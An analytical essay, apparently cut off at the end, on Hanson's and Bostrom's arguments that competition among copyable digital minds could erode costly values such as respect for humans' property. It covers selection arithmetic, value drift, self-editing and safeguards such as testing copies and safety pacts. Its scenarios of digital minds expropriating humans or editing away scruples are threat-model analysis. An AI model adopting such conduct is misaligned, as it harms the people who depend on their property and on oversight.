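# Competition among copyable digital minds and the survival of costly values, including respect for human property

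## Copyable minds, subsistence wages and humans who live on property

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether someone copied it from a human brain or built it from scratch. It could run on any suitable computer, or on a million of them at once. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what a society of such minds would look like. A recurring worry is that if digital minds multiply until most earn only enough to keep running, those that spend anything on ends other than earning and copying will lose ground to those that don't. Leisure, art and friendship might disappear as a result, and so might the willingness to let humans who no longer work keep what they own. Respect for human property is a good test case for this worry because so much human welfare would depend on it.

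### What an em is

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the most detailed version of the scenario. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) imagines that neuroscientists learn to model the brain's small units, such as synapses and cells, well before anyone understands how the brain produces thought. Technicians then take one particular brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and rebuild the brain as a computer model. If the model of each unit is good enough, the computer responds to what it sees and hears much as that person would have. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. He called the result an upload in 1994 and later an em, short for emulation. An em made from a contract lawyer knows contract law and has the lawyer's habits and temper. Whether it feels anything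 is disputed, but the economic analysis doesn't depend on the answer.

Copying an upload produces a new mind much faster than having a child does. A couple can produce about one child a year, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out, and the child needs about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. An upload's copy is an adult immediately, and Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) estimates that an upload population could double in days or less. The copy is also already trained, so nobody has to pay for its schooling, and it has the same values as the original, whereas children pick up their parents' values loosely, if at all. Hanson thought this would make Darwinian selection act on values again, because lineages (all the copies, and copies of copies, of one original) could grow quickly while keeping their values intact.

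### From one lawyer to a subsistence economy

In Hanson's 1994 illustration, someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether more copies of her exist, only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She agrees if a lawyer's wage, plus interest on whatever the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy must start life in debt for its own hardware. Every copy can get the same offer and reason the same way, so the number of lawyers grows and their wage falls until it reaches her minimum.

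Most em lawyers might find copying themselves repellent and refuse to do it, but this would make little difference to the wage. A few willing lawyers are enough to push it down to about the lowest level that any of them will accept, provided there are too many of them to form a cartel. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

Wages might fall until almost no capable em thinks another copy worth making, which Hanson called a values limit. Or they might fall further, to a subsistence limit, where an even poorer em would work so badly that it couldn't cover its own costs. Hanson granted that ordinary people's values would stop wages from falling to subsistence if those values lasted, since few people would choose such a life. But he didn't expect them to last, because investors who want their loans back would look for the rare capable people who find life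 good even when it is hard, and before long most ems would descend from those people.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities, once employers can choose among ems of a thousand different humans and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to em minds. In his scenario, the typical em runs at a thousand times human speed and the economy doubles every few weeks. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) found such rapid growth fantastical and noted that even zoning could prevent it. He may well be right, but slower growth wouldn't keep wages up. Wages fall because the number of workers grows faster than the economy, which happens more easily when the economy grows slowly.

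Humans lose their jobs to uploads mainly because uploads cost less. In an email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson insisted that he had never claimed uploads would be more capable than people, only that they would cost much less (Hanson and Hughes, 2006). In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Klein (2016) asked whether humans and machines might keep complementary jobs, and Hanson answered that uploads are too much like humans for that. The advantages that make uploads the better hire for one job probably apply to most others.

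On Hanson's account, humans then retire rich, because they start out owning the land, shares and patents, which the em economy makes more valuable. The 1994 essay says this requires people to have spread their wealth across the different kinds of capital, including firms that lend to uploads, and enough of the uploads' wages to go to repaying the loans. The human share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the total that humans own grows fast. Hanson told Klein that this holds for humans "collectively". Someone who has only a salary gains nothing, so Hanson wants everyone to hold assets or insurance before the transition.

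The same argument applies to artificial general intelligence that doesn't come from scanning brains. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a textbook model in which the wage is proportional to A × K^b × L^(a−1). A stands for technology, K for capital and L for the supply of labour, while a and b lie between 0 and 1. Since a − 1 is negative, more workers mean a lower wage. If a is one half, for example, quadrupling the workforce halves the wage if nothing else changes. More capital or better technology raises the wage. Copying matters because it could raise L faster than anyone can raise K or A. Hanson's book assumes that ems arrive while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human level. That assumption now looks wrong, but the wage argument needs only minds that are cheap to copy and good at the work.

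### Four terms

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. A woman who dances alone in her kitchen because she likes dancing is acting on one. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. A driver who slows down for a speed camera to avoid a fine has an instrumental reason to keep to the limit, and he speeds up again once he has passed the camera.

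Fitness here means how fast a lineage's copies or resources grow relative to its rivals', regardless of whether its way of life is good. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community whose women have averaged nine children each, which makes them far fitter than neighbours who have two. Few people aim at fitness as such, and Bostrom observes that men who did would be eager to donate to sperm banks.

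A Malthusian population is one that grows until average income has fallen to about subsistence. In a farming village before industry, a run of good harvests let more children survive, but the same fields then had to feed more people, and the grandchildren ate no better than their grandparents had. Over the last two centuries, economies have grown faster than populations. Bostrom attributes this to people not wanting as many children as they could support and to human reproduction being slow. Copying removes the second limit at once, and if even a few lineages want as many copies as they can pay for, their growth removes the first as well. Settling space wouldn't help for long, because even expansion in all directions at the speed of light increases resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying increases the population exponentially.

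### The erosion argument

Those terms let us state the worry as an argument and check each part. Most of the argument comes from Bostrom's paper, and the rest comes from Hanson's essay.

1. Digital minds copy freely and cheaply.
2. Their numbers grow until typical income is about subsistence.
3. Lineages differ in their values, and copies inherit the values of their originals.
4. Some values cost their holders resources that rivals put into growth.
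5. Lineages with costly values therefore grow more slowly, and their rivals displace them.

Bostrom imagines uploads who insist on doing tasks themselves when they could buy the same service for less, like people who knit their own cardigans. This is harmless in a rich society, but in a Malthusian one the extra expense leaves them less to spend on upkeep or on their next copy. Over enough generations their numbers dwindle, and the greater the expense, the faster the decline.

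Bostrom wanted to cast doubt on the assumption that evolution, left to itself, will keep producing good outcomes. He doesn't claim that this scenario will happen, and each of its five steps can fail.

Governments might restrict copying, which Hughes favoured, but Hanson replied that the limits would be hard to enforce. In his example, the hardware for one em costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An em who needs 10,000 workers for a new business would have to pay $1,000,000 a year to hire them legally. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. To prevent this, inspectors might have to check every machine that can run an em efficiently, in every country. Hughes accepted that this would require global governance and thought it worth having.

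Income might stay above subsistence even with free copying. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says his prediction of low wages assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings and that ems haven't organised to avoid competing with each other. Copies of one original might organise more easily than strangers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. But a lineage whose members cooperate perfectly would still compete with other lineages, so this cooperation would help keep wages up only if it extended to them.

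The claim about differing values fails if all digital minds share the same values and keep them through every copy, because selection then has no differences to act on. The claim about cost fails for any value that doesn't put its holders at a competitive disadvantage, or that helps them compete, as a liking for hard work surely would. Even if a value is costly, a strong enough authority could use taxes or subsidies to stop its holders from falling behind.

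"Displace" can also mean two things, which Bostrom distinguishes. Faster-growing agents may end up with everything the slower ones had, so that the slower ones die out. Or the slower ones may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of a growing world. Hanson's retired humans are displaced only in the second, milder sense, since their share falls while their wealth rises. Bostrom would call even this a disaster, because so many resources might have supported better lives instead. He also doubted that the outcome would stay mild, since the slower growers might not be able to stop the faster ones from taking their property, and humans living on dividends would depend almost entirely on theirs.

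### Caring about owners and leaving them alone

Whether digital minds will still care about humans is a separate question from whether they will still leave human property alone, though discussions often treat the two as one. A tenant can pay rent for thirty years to a landlord she can't stand, and a son who loves his mother can take control of her bank account.

Hanson cares mostly about the property. In a blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares humans with no skills left to sell to a person choosing a foreign country to retire to. She would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and pay little attention to how the locals answer surveys about their values. Such humans, he says, need robots to respect law enough to leave their savings alone. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that this sets the bar low, because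 trading with the world economy is nice but having it devoted to pleasing you would be far better.

Caring about humans is more vulnerable to competition than leaving their property alone. An em that cares about humans for their own sake will presumably spend something on them now and then, and near subsistence that makes its concern the kind of costly terminal value the erosion argument is about. An em with no feeling for humans could still leave their property alone for an instrumental reason, such as fear of punishment. It is hard to tell from present-day society which motive keeps people from taking property. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, notes that people don't band together to rob the elderly, and that law would explain this, but so would compassion, or just wanting to look good.

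Idle owners, humans who live on property income and do no work that digital minds need, are the hard case. Grace starts from the simple rule that a creature able to take someone's property gains by doing so if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the victim would have produced with it. (She doubts that a rule for one strong party and one weak one carries over to a society of many.) Someone who robs a worker can lose the worker's future output. Idle owners supply only capital, and a factory runs just as well under a new owner, which leaves only the cost of the theft itself to protect them.

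Ems would have much to gain by taking human property. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan describes humans in this scenario as "true rentiers" who hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing, among ems who vastly outnumber them. On Hanson's illustrative figure of a dollar a year for hardware, the $40,000 a year that a retired couple draws from their investments would cover the hardware costs of 40,000 ems.

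Hanson compares humans who live on property to today's pensioners, whom workers could rob but don't. He concedes that workers expect to grow old while ems don't expect to become human, but answers that ems also retire and are vulnerable in similar ways. Caplan objects that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating the humans, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent. That figure implies about a hundred generations a year (0.995 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.61). It also assumes that every generation carries the same independent risk, which overstates the danger if the same courts and contracts restrain them all, and understates it if ems drift further from humans over time, as Caplan expects ems with human-like minds to do. He doubts that ems would expropriate humans, because he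 thinks people would choose docile minds to emulate. But if ems are as human as Hanson supposes, about a thousand em generations in a row would have to leave a retiree's savings alone for her to keep them for ten years.

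## How selection removes a value that costs its holder income

If an em loses any income by leaving a retiree's savings alone, her lineage grows slightly more slowly than one willing to take them. How long this scruple lasts depends on how much income it costs and how often ems copy themselves. Whether ems with the scruple die out or only become a minority depends on how poor they are, and therefore on their wages.

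### How copying brings wages and hardware costs together

Suppose an em accountant earns $500 a year and the computer that runs her rents for $100. Anyone who rents another computer for a copy of her has $400 a year to share with the copy, so people keep making copies. Each copy adds to the supply of accountants, which lowers their wage, and to the demand for computers, which raises the rent. Shulman expects copying to continue until the rising price of computing meets the falling wage, perhaps at $150. If factories can build computers quickly, the rent hardly rises and the wage falls close to $100.

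In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson adds two smaller items to the rent. The first is the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. If training one accountant costs $1 million and 100,000 copies of her then go to work, each copy has to earn back only $10, whereas a human accountant has to earn back all of her own training cost. The second is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job, because two will undercut each other while a single willing em could hold out for more.

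Talent doesn't raise an em's pay much either. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em*, in a passage Econlib reproduces, that the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, so employers needn't pay extra for them. If employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers are expensive, em employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Even very fast economic growth wouldn't keep wages up for long. Hanson told the Jim Rutt Show that an em economy might double roughly every month, compared with every fifteen years today. But the number of ems could grow even faster, and monthly doubling would soon reach physical limits.

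Bostrom had these limits in mind when he contrasted exponential copying with polynomial growth in resources. If settlers leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they have reached after t years is proportional to t³. Between year 100 and year 200, that volume grows eightfold. A population that doubles every 25 years, as some human populations have, grows sixteenfold over the same century. Over the next century, the volume grows by a factor of about 3.4, while the population grows sixteenfold again. Ems who doubled their numbers every week would run out of matter before the first settlers reached the nearest star. Better technology could get more value from each kilogram of matter, but to keep incomes up it would have to improve as fast as ems multiplied.

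### The arithmetic of selection

Now suppose that some ems have a value that costs them income. Call them holders and everyone else non-holders. A generation is one round of earning money and spending it on copies. In each generation the non-holders multiply by some factor g, which can be above or below one. The selection cost, s, is the fraction by which the value lowers its holders' growth, so the holders multiply by g × (1 − s). If we divide the number of holders by the number of non-holders, g cancels:

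odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − s)^t

The odds are the number of holders for each non-holder, so a 99 per cent share means odds of 99 to 1. Because g has dropped out, the odds fall at the same rate whether the population is growing rapidly or not at all.

Suppose 99 per cent of ems start with the value and s is 1 per cent. Holders fall to half the population when 0.99^t = 1/99, so t = ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.99 = 4.595 ÷ 0.01005, or about 457 generations. The odds take another 457 generations to fall from even to 1 to 99, so holders make up 1 per cent of the population after about 914 generations. If s is 0.1 per cent, both declines take about ten times as long.

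| Selection cost | Holders' share falls from 99% to | Generations | If a generation lasts a day | If a generation lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 457 | 1.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 1% | 1% | 914 | 2.5 years | 17.5 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 4,593 | 12.6 years | 88 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,186 | 25 years | 176 years |

It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. The daily figures fit an economy in which lineages rent computers by the day and spend each day's earnings on the next day's copies. Hanson expects something partly like this. He told io9 that an em who works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work as one who also rests for sixteen, so he thinks most em workers would be short-lived copies. If a generation instead lasts a month, the time he expects the economy to take to double, 457 generations take 38 years. But shares can change faster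 than the economy grows, because a lineage that outbids another takes over the other's computers.

Even the fastest of these declines would seem slow to the ems. Holders would take fifteen months to fall to half the population, which an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience as more than twelve centuries. The decline would also be easy to miss at first, because 90 per cent of ems would still have the value after 239 of the 457 generations.

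Starting with very few non-holders delays the outcome relatively little. If only one em in a million lacks the value, holders fall to half the population after about 1,375 generations, only three times as long as when one in a hundred lacks it.

Restraint in copying can itself be the costly value. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagines a world in which 99 per cent of people make one copy a year and the other 1 per cent also make an extra copy every ten years. The restrained majority doubles each year while the rest multiply by about 2.1, so s is a little under 5 per cent. By the formula, the majority would fall to half the population after about 94 years.

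This assumes that s stays constant, that copies inherit the value faithfully and that nobody adopts or abandons it later. It also assumes that s is the net cost, since a break that makes an em work better afterwards may cost her nothing overall. Hanson therefore expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, and to remove only the "frills" that don't pay for themselves. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having many would become numerous for a while and then be outcompeted too.

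Human history is weak evidence against this argument, even though people kept music and friendship while living near subsistence for most of it. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson points out that near-subsistence wages applied to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and still apply to a billion people. But at 25 years to a generation, the formula's 457 generations for a value that costs 1 per cent take more than 11,000 years, about as long as people have farmed. Such a value could have lasted through all of recorded history even if children inherited values perfectly, which they don't. Expensive habits should have disappeared much sooner, so their survival is better evidence that they were useful, or that parents passed them on too loosely for selection to work.

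### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom's two scenarios illustrate how much this process might remove. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", researchers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better, which creates pressure to standardise. An upload who used to do her own accounts finds it cheaper to buy time on someone else's arithmetic module. Later she hires a language module to express her thoughts, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and manages her life accordingly.

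An upload saves a little each time she buys thinking from others instead of doing it herself. Wanting to do one's own thinking is therefore a costly value, and uploads who insist on it are gradually outcompeted by those who buy. The result might be a rich and complex society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't mind machines replacing humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters just as much on silicon.

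Bostrom admits that standardisation might fail. Mathematics, language and executive modules might work well only when made to fit one another, so the most efficient package could still be roughly a human mind. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between brains, some quite different design may work better.

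The loss of consciousness is the most speculative part of the story, and Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", doesn't depend on it. The workers are still conscious, but they spend their lives on repetitive work that improves some measure of output in the eighth decimal place. They no longer joke, dance, play games or chat with friends. People enjoy these things because such tastes helped their ancestors leave descendants, and Bostrom sees no reason to assume that the tastes will remain advantageous.

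Suppose an em spends six minutes of each ten-hour working day, or 1 per cent of it, on jokes that do nothing for her work. If her lineage would otherwise have spent the lost earnings on making copies, s is about 1 per cent. With daily generations, joking would go from nearly universal to rare in two and a half years. However, jokes may well make up for the lost time by helping colleagues get along.

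### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom uses "outcompeted" to mean either dying out or holding a shrinking share of a growing world. We can't determine from the formula for the odds which will happen, because g cancels out of it, so we have to go back to what each em earns and spends.

Suppose a computer rents for $100 per generation. Non-holders spend all their wages on running copies, while holders first spend $5 each on the costly value.

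If the wage is $101, a hundred holders together earn $10,100 and have $9,600 left after paying for their value. That is enough to rent 96 computers, so four holders have to stop running. The group shrinks by the same 4% every generation, and after a hundred generations fewer than two of the original hundred are left. A hundred non-holders can afford 101 computers, so their numbers grow.

If the wage is $150, a hundred holders have $14,500 left and can rent 145 computers, while a hundred non-holders can rent 150. The holders' share still falls, with s at about 3.3 per cent, but their number grows every generation. As long as income stays comfortably above subsistence, holders can keep losing share without dying out.

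In general, if non-holders multiply by g each generation and holders by g × (1 − s), holders die out when g × (1 − s) stays below one. When it stays at one or above, holders survive but become a smaller share of the population. If s is 1 per cent, the number of holders stays constant when non-holders grow by just over 1 per cent a generation.

A high wage can't protect a costly value by itself, though. If the number of computers is fixed, ems who earn $150 can all afford to make more copies, but there are no spare computers to run them on. They bid against each other until the rent rises to meet the wage, and then the holders of the costly value start to dwindle again. For ems who rent, high income protects the value only while factories add computers about as fast as ems can pay for them. An em who owns her computer is better off because nobody can raise her rent.

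How bad it is to fall behind depends on the value. Hanson's 1994 essay advises people who don't want many copies of themselves to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage", which seems a minor hardship. Bostrom regrets the loss of resources that could have supported better lives, but he allows that fast-growing agents could be good on balance if they left everyone else with more resources in total, even if their share were smaller.

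Either view may be reasonable for something like knitting cardigans, since the knitters can go on enjoying it even if they are only 1 per cent of ems. Respect for human property is different, because idle owners depend on what everyone else does. If only 1 per cent of ems respect property, the other 99 per cent can still rob the humans. An honest lineage that falls behind may therefore protect a retiree little better than one that dies out.

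### How far above subsistence?

In a review of Hanson's book, Peter McCluskey asked whether wages "somewhat close" to subsistence meant 50 per cent or 1 per cent above it. He thought Hanson hinted at 50 per cent, and he worried that short summaries of the book would hide the difference. The difference matters for the holders in the example above, who flourish on a 50 per cent margin but die out on a 1 per cent margin.

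McCluskey also doubted that such ems would be poor in any clear sense, since one could just as well describe them as rich people with very high living expenses. That seems fair as a point about their comfort, but selection depends on how much they have left after paying those expenses.

Some of the disagreement is about what "subsistence" means. Gregory Clark's chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* defines it as the income at which births equal deaths. That income can be well above what people need to survive if they won't have children until they can support them decently. England's population was steady in the mid-seventeenth century, yet even unskilled farm labourers earned well above what they needed to stay alive. The equivalent for ems is the income at which new copies start as fast as old ones stop. It could stay well above the cost of hardware while most ems refused to make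 copies that would have a hard life, but that refusal is itself a costly value, so selection would make it less common.

Hanson later tried to estimate how much the most successful ems might keep. In *Boost For Being Best*, a blog post drawn from his draft for the paperback edition, he assumes that employers can choose among ems of 10 billion people for each task. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 billion people is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and about 0.147 above the second best. Using the spread of present-day wages, Hanson converts this gap into a productivity lead of just over 3 per cent. An employer could therefore pay the best clan (his word for a lineage, all the copies of one human) that much more than its nearest rival without losing money. The clan could take its premium as twenty extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour day.

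He considers this an underestimate, because most human abilities have more extreme outliers than a normal distribution predicts and because the top two clans might agree not to undercut each other. His final estimate is two to six extra minutes of leisure per hour of work, or roughly 3 to 10 per cent of working time, on top of the about six minutes of breaks per hour that ems would need anyway to do their best work. When a commenter asked why a clan would spend its surplus on its workers' leisure, Hanson, who had calculated only the size of the surplus, agreed that it wasn't obvious how clans would spend it.

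These figures fall between McCluskey's two. A clan with a 3 per cent lead over every other clan could spend 2 per cent of its income on honesty and keep its jobs, but it has no lead over its own copies. A copy that drops the honesty does the same work as the others and has an extra 2 per cent to spend on growth, so the selection rule also applies inside the clan. Only a clan that controls which of its members get copied can prevent this. It needs similar control to keep its premium, because a copy facing deletion would do the job for a cent more than its hardware costs. Hanson answers that clans which can't coordinate their wage demands never recover what they spend on training and marketing, so they disappear. He may be right, but his answer assumes a lot of discipline within clans.

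Thin margins also mean that displacement can happen much faster than the table suggests. Suppose computers rent for $100 and ems earn $102 on them, and then a new lineage appears that can earn $107 on the same machines. It can offer $103 and still make a profit, and at that rent every other em who depends on wages falls a dollar short, so they are all displaced at once. Shulman similarly argues that even a modest gain in productivity could let a new lineage price its rivals out of existence. A wider margin would only delay this. If the others earn $150, a newcomer that earns $155 can still price them out, but it must first bid the rent up by half, which takes longer if factories are still adding computers.

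People might also give up a costly value before competition forces them to. Bostrom suggests that societies may cut back on their more enjoyable activities in advance if they expect those activities to put them at a disadvantage. An em could do the same with a scruple if it expects the scruple to leave it with fewer descendants and cares more about having descendants than about keeping the scruple.

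### Limits on copying

Bostrom thinks a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grew. If the number of uploads doubles every week and the economy doubles every month, the cost of the guarantee grows about sixteenfold in a month while the tax base only doubles.

A minimum wage avoids that problem because the employer pays it, but Hanson told io9 that jurisdictions with one would be at a disadvantage against those without. He expects the em economy to develop in the few places that welcome ems early, and those places to dominate the world soon afterwards. This assumes that they can outgrow the others before anyone stops them.

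A cap on the number of ems would do more for incomes, but whether it would also stop selection depends on how the permits to run them are allocated. Suppose a law allowed a million ems, each with a permit that its holder could sell. With so few accountants, an em accountant might earn $500 a year on a computer that rents for $100. A buyer would then pay up to $400 a year for the right to run one more, so permits would cost about that much, and an em who had to buy one would be back at subsistence. A lineage that spent nothing on honesty could bid slightly more than an honest one, so the permits would gradually pass to dishonest lineages. If the law instead gave each lineage a fixed number of permits that it couldn't sell, no lineage could expand by displacing another, and selection would continue only among the copies within each lineage.

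One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed something close to that. The law would treat an original and all its copies as a single citizen with one vote and one basic income, and that citizen would have to support its own copies. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would then impoverish only itself. Another commenter replied that less efficient citizens would still have to defend their resources against more efficient ones, which spend more of theirs on competing. He added that most individual ems might still be poor, because most would belong to the lineages with the most copies. Both objections seem right, but the poverty of other lineages' copies wouldn't force an honest lineage to change its behavior.

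Lineages might also limit how many copies they run. Hanson's 1994 essay compares trained uploads to software, which sells for well above the cost of one more copy because the maker has to recover the cost of development. A lineage might centrally cap its numbers for the same reason, and Shulman expects his superorganisms to be especially good at this. The cap would keep the lineage's income up until another lineage learned the same trade and offered to do it for less.

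### Living on capital

The minds discussed so far live on wages. In *The Age of Em*, humans live on property instead, and some ems might too. Caplan disagrees with Hanson about much of this scenario, but in *What the Future Holds* he agrees that human owners would consume far more than subsistence even after wages had fallen to that level.

Bostrom was more pessimistic in *Superintelligence*, where he imagined that most humans might scrape by on savings or state support, unable to afford anti-ageing medicine and the other advances around them. The reading-group post argues that this is unlikely, and that humans with some investments would do quite well, provided that others don't steal too much of their property or trick them out of it, and that the human population doesn't grow too much.

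Selection still works on owners, but through their wealth. Two owners might each start with $1 million and earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests all of it. The other spends 1 per cent of her wealth each year on something she values for its own sake, so her fortune grows at 4 per cent. After a century the first has about $131 million and the second about $50 million. Her share of their combined wealth has dropped from 50 to 28 per cent, even though she is about fifty times richer than when she started. She will run out of money only if she regularly spends more than her investments earn.

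An owner who lives on her capital can keep a costly value and fall behind without dying out, and unlike the well-paid em who rents, she doesn't need a high wage to do it. An em with savings could do the same. But she does need others to leave her capital alone. Bostrom notes that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the fast growers to resources that the slow growers never owned. In Hanson's scenario, though, most of the minds that would have to respect those rights are ems living on wages, with perhaps a few per cent of their income to spare.

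## Where cheaper values come from: existing variety, drift and self-editing

Selection can't remove respect for human property, however costly, if every em has it and every copy keeps it. In the odds formula, the number of non-holders would start at zero and stay there, because zero multiplied by any growth rate is zero. So the erosion argument needs a source of minds that lack the value.

Competition can displace a value even if very few ems lose it. Suppose every em has the value at first, holders make 1 per cent fewer copies each generation, and one holder in a million loses the value each generation. Holders fall to half the population after about 920 generations, only twice as long as when one em in a hundred lacked the value from the start.

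### The first people scanned

Some of these minds would be there from the start, because people differ. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and happily give up leisure if that let them make more. Perfect copying would not protect against them, because it preserves their values as faithfully as anyone else's. They would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen.

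But perhaps only a few people will become ems. *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld's notes on Hanson's book, puts the number of lineages that dominate the em world at roughly a thousand. A group that small could leave out rare types by chance. If employers picked a thousand founders at random, a trait found in one person in a million would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being included. A trait found in one person in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance, or 26 per cent if there were only three hundred founders.

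But a rare trait that does appear among the founders starts with a much larger share of the population than it had among humans. If one founder in a thousand lacks the costly value and all lineages start out equal in size, ems that hold it fall to half the population after about 690 generations, half the time it takes when one em in a million initially lacks it.

People who would take a stranger's savings if they could get away with it are surely more common than one in a thousand, so luck won't keep them out. Only deliberate screening could, and employers will mostly screen for other things. Oesterheld expects selection to favour people who want many copies of themselves, as well as those who find a hard life good. Employers' screening for intelligence might help human owners, since smarter people also tend to be more cooperative and law-abiding. But children may adapt to the em world more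 easily than adults, which could favour ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely to be psychopaths themselves.

Oesterheld thinks arguments like these should shift our probabilities by single percentage points at most. That seems sensible for the typical em, but selection depends more on the exceptions. Ten dishonest founders in a thousand would be plenty for it to act on.

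### Copies that change after copying

Random copying errors are the easiest source of variation to stop. Bostrom points out that technicians can check a copy against the original several times before running it. Designers of self-reproducing machines could also encrypt the control systems, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine rather than produce a slightly different one.

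However, this guarantees only that the copy starts out the same. Suppose a lawyer em makes two verified copies. One joins a firm that manages pensions, and the other joins a firm whose partners joke about how easy it would be to empty retirees' accounts. After ten years of subjective time, the copies may disagree about whether emptying those accounts is wrong, even though neither contains a copying error. Bostrom mentions that a fitness-maximising character could emerge through ordinary growth and maturation, with no early sign of one, and he thinks new ideas picked up from other minds could have the same effect. Shulman raises the same worry about copies with different experiences. Copies that an operator regularly resets to a saved state have less time to change.

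Minds that share modules could also change in unplanned ways. An upload might sincerely want to obey the law but use a planning module that is very good at finding loopholes. Neither is dishonest on its own, but together they could use a loophole to take a retiree's house. Bostrom argues more generally that recombined modules can have effects that are hard to predict from the parts.

To stop all such changes, a society might have to ban personal experimentation and enhancement and never reorganise itself. Bostrom finds this "fossilized" world undesirable, and it would have trouble competing with any society that kept learning. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main defence, though he thinks it could help in particular cases, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

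### Enhancement and its side effects

Ems would have strong reasons to alter their own minds even if they were happy with their values. Shulman describes how a lineage could run thousands or millions of copies of one em, teach each in a different way, test them, and use the best performers as templates for the next round, deleting the rest to free their computers. It could do the same with changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

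Some of those improvements might also risk causing insanity or changing values. Shulman argues that competition could force ems to adopt them anyway. Suppose a tweak raises output by 5 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of removing a lineage's respect for property. A lineage that earns only 2 per cent more than its rent can't refuse the tweak for long, because lineages that accept it can bid the rent up by more than 2 per cent.

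One such tweak carries little risk, but the risks add up. If a lineage adopted a thousand of them, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of removing the value, its chance of keeping the value would be about 1 in 23,000. Even among a thousand such lineages, probably none would keep it.

This calculation assumes that nobody tests the copies. Shulman thinks a lineage could subject its copies to exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software to learn where their loyalties lie. A lineage could use the same methods to reject any tweak that made its copies dishonest. But it would sometimes have to reject its most productive template, while a rival that tested only for output would keep one like it.

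Bostrom suggests another safeguard, which he calls a "safety pact". Before altering herself, an em gives agents she trusts the power to undo the change if they think it has altered her in a way she wouldn't have approved of beforehand. She could appoint a copy of herself to this role and let it reverse the change within a set period.

The idea is attractive because the overseer has the old values and can look at the results, while the altered em may no longer see anything wrong. But an overseer running full-time for every hundred workers adds about 1 per cent to the lineage's hardware bill, as much as the scruple itself costs in the examples so far. The pact might still pay for itself, since a lineage also wants to know if a tweak has made its workers insane or disloyal. It can't help with changes that the em approves of, however, and it has no effect on lineages that never sign one.

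### Editing by employers and ancestors

An em's employer or the owner of its hardware might also edit its values. Oesterheld mentions that ems could be made especially thoughtful or friendly, and an employer would presumably want workers who don't steal from the firm. It has much less reason to pay for workers who also respect the savings of retirees who aren't its customers. If engineers can separate honesty toward the employer from honesty in general, the cheaper worker is one who is honest only toward the employer. If they can't, making ems honest toward their employers may also give human property owners some unintended protection.

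An em may be able to protect her values if she can refuse edits, but otherwise her attachment to them does little to preserve them. Oesterheld suggests that ems in an unregulated world might not even be able to veto being copied. An employer could then copy an em, edit the copy and switch off the original.

Ems may also want to edit their own descendants. Shulman imagines an em who cares equally about two copies she is about to make. Her wishes will probably be best served if the copies care equally about each other, so she has a reason to give them a loyalty she never felt toward copies made from others in her lineage. That needn't make them hostile to humans, but a lineage whose members would do anything for each other could be a threat to people with savings.

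### Why a mind would normally refuse to edit itself

Self-editing seems to be the quickest way for a costly value to disappear. An em who finds that honesty puts her at a disadvantage could delete it overnight, while selection might take hundreds of generations to remove it. But a well-known argument holds that she wouldn't want to delete it.

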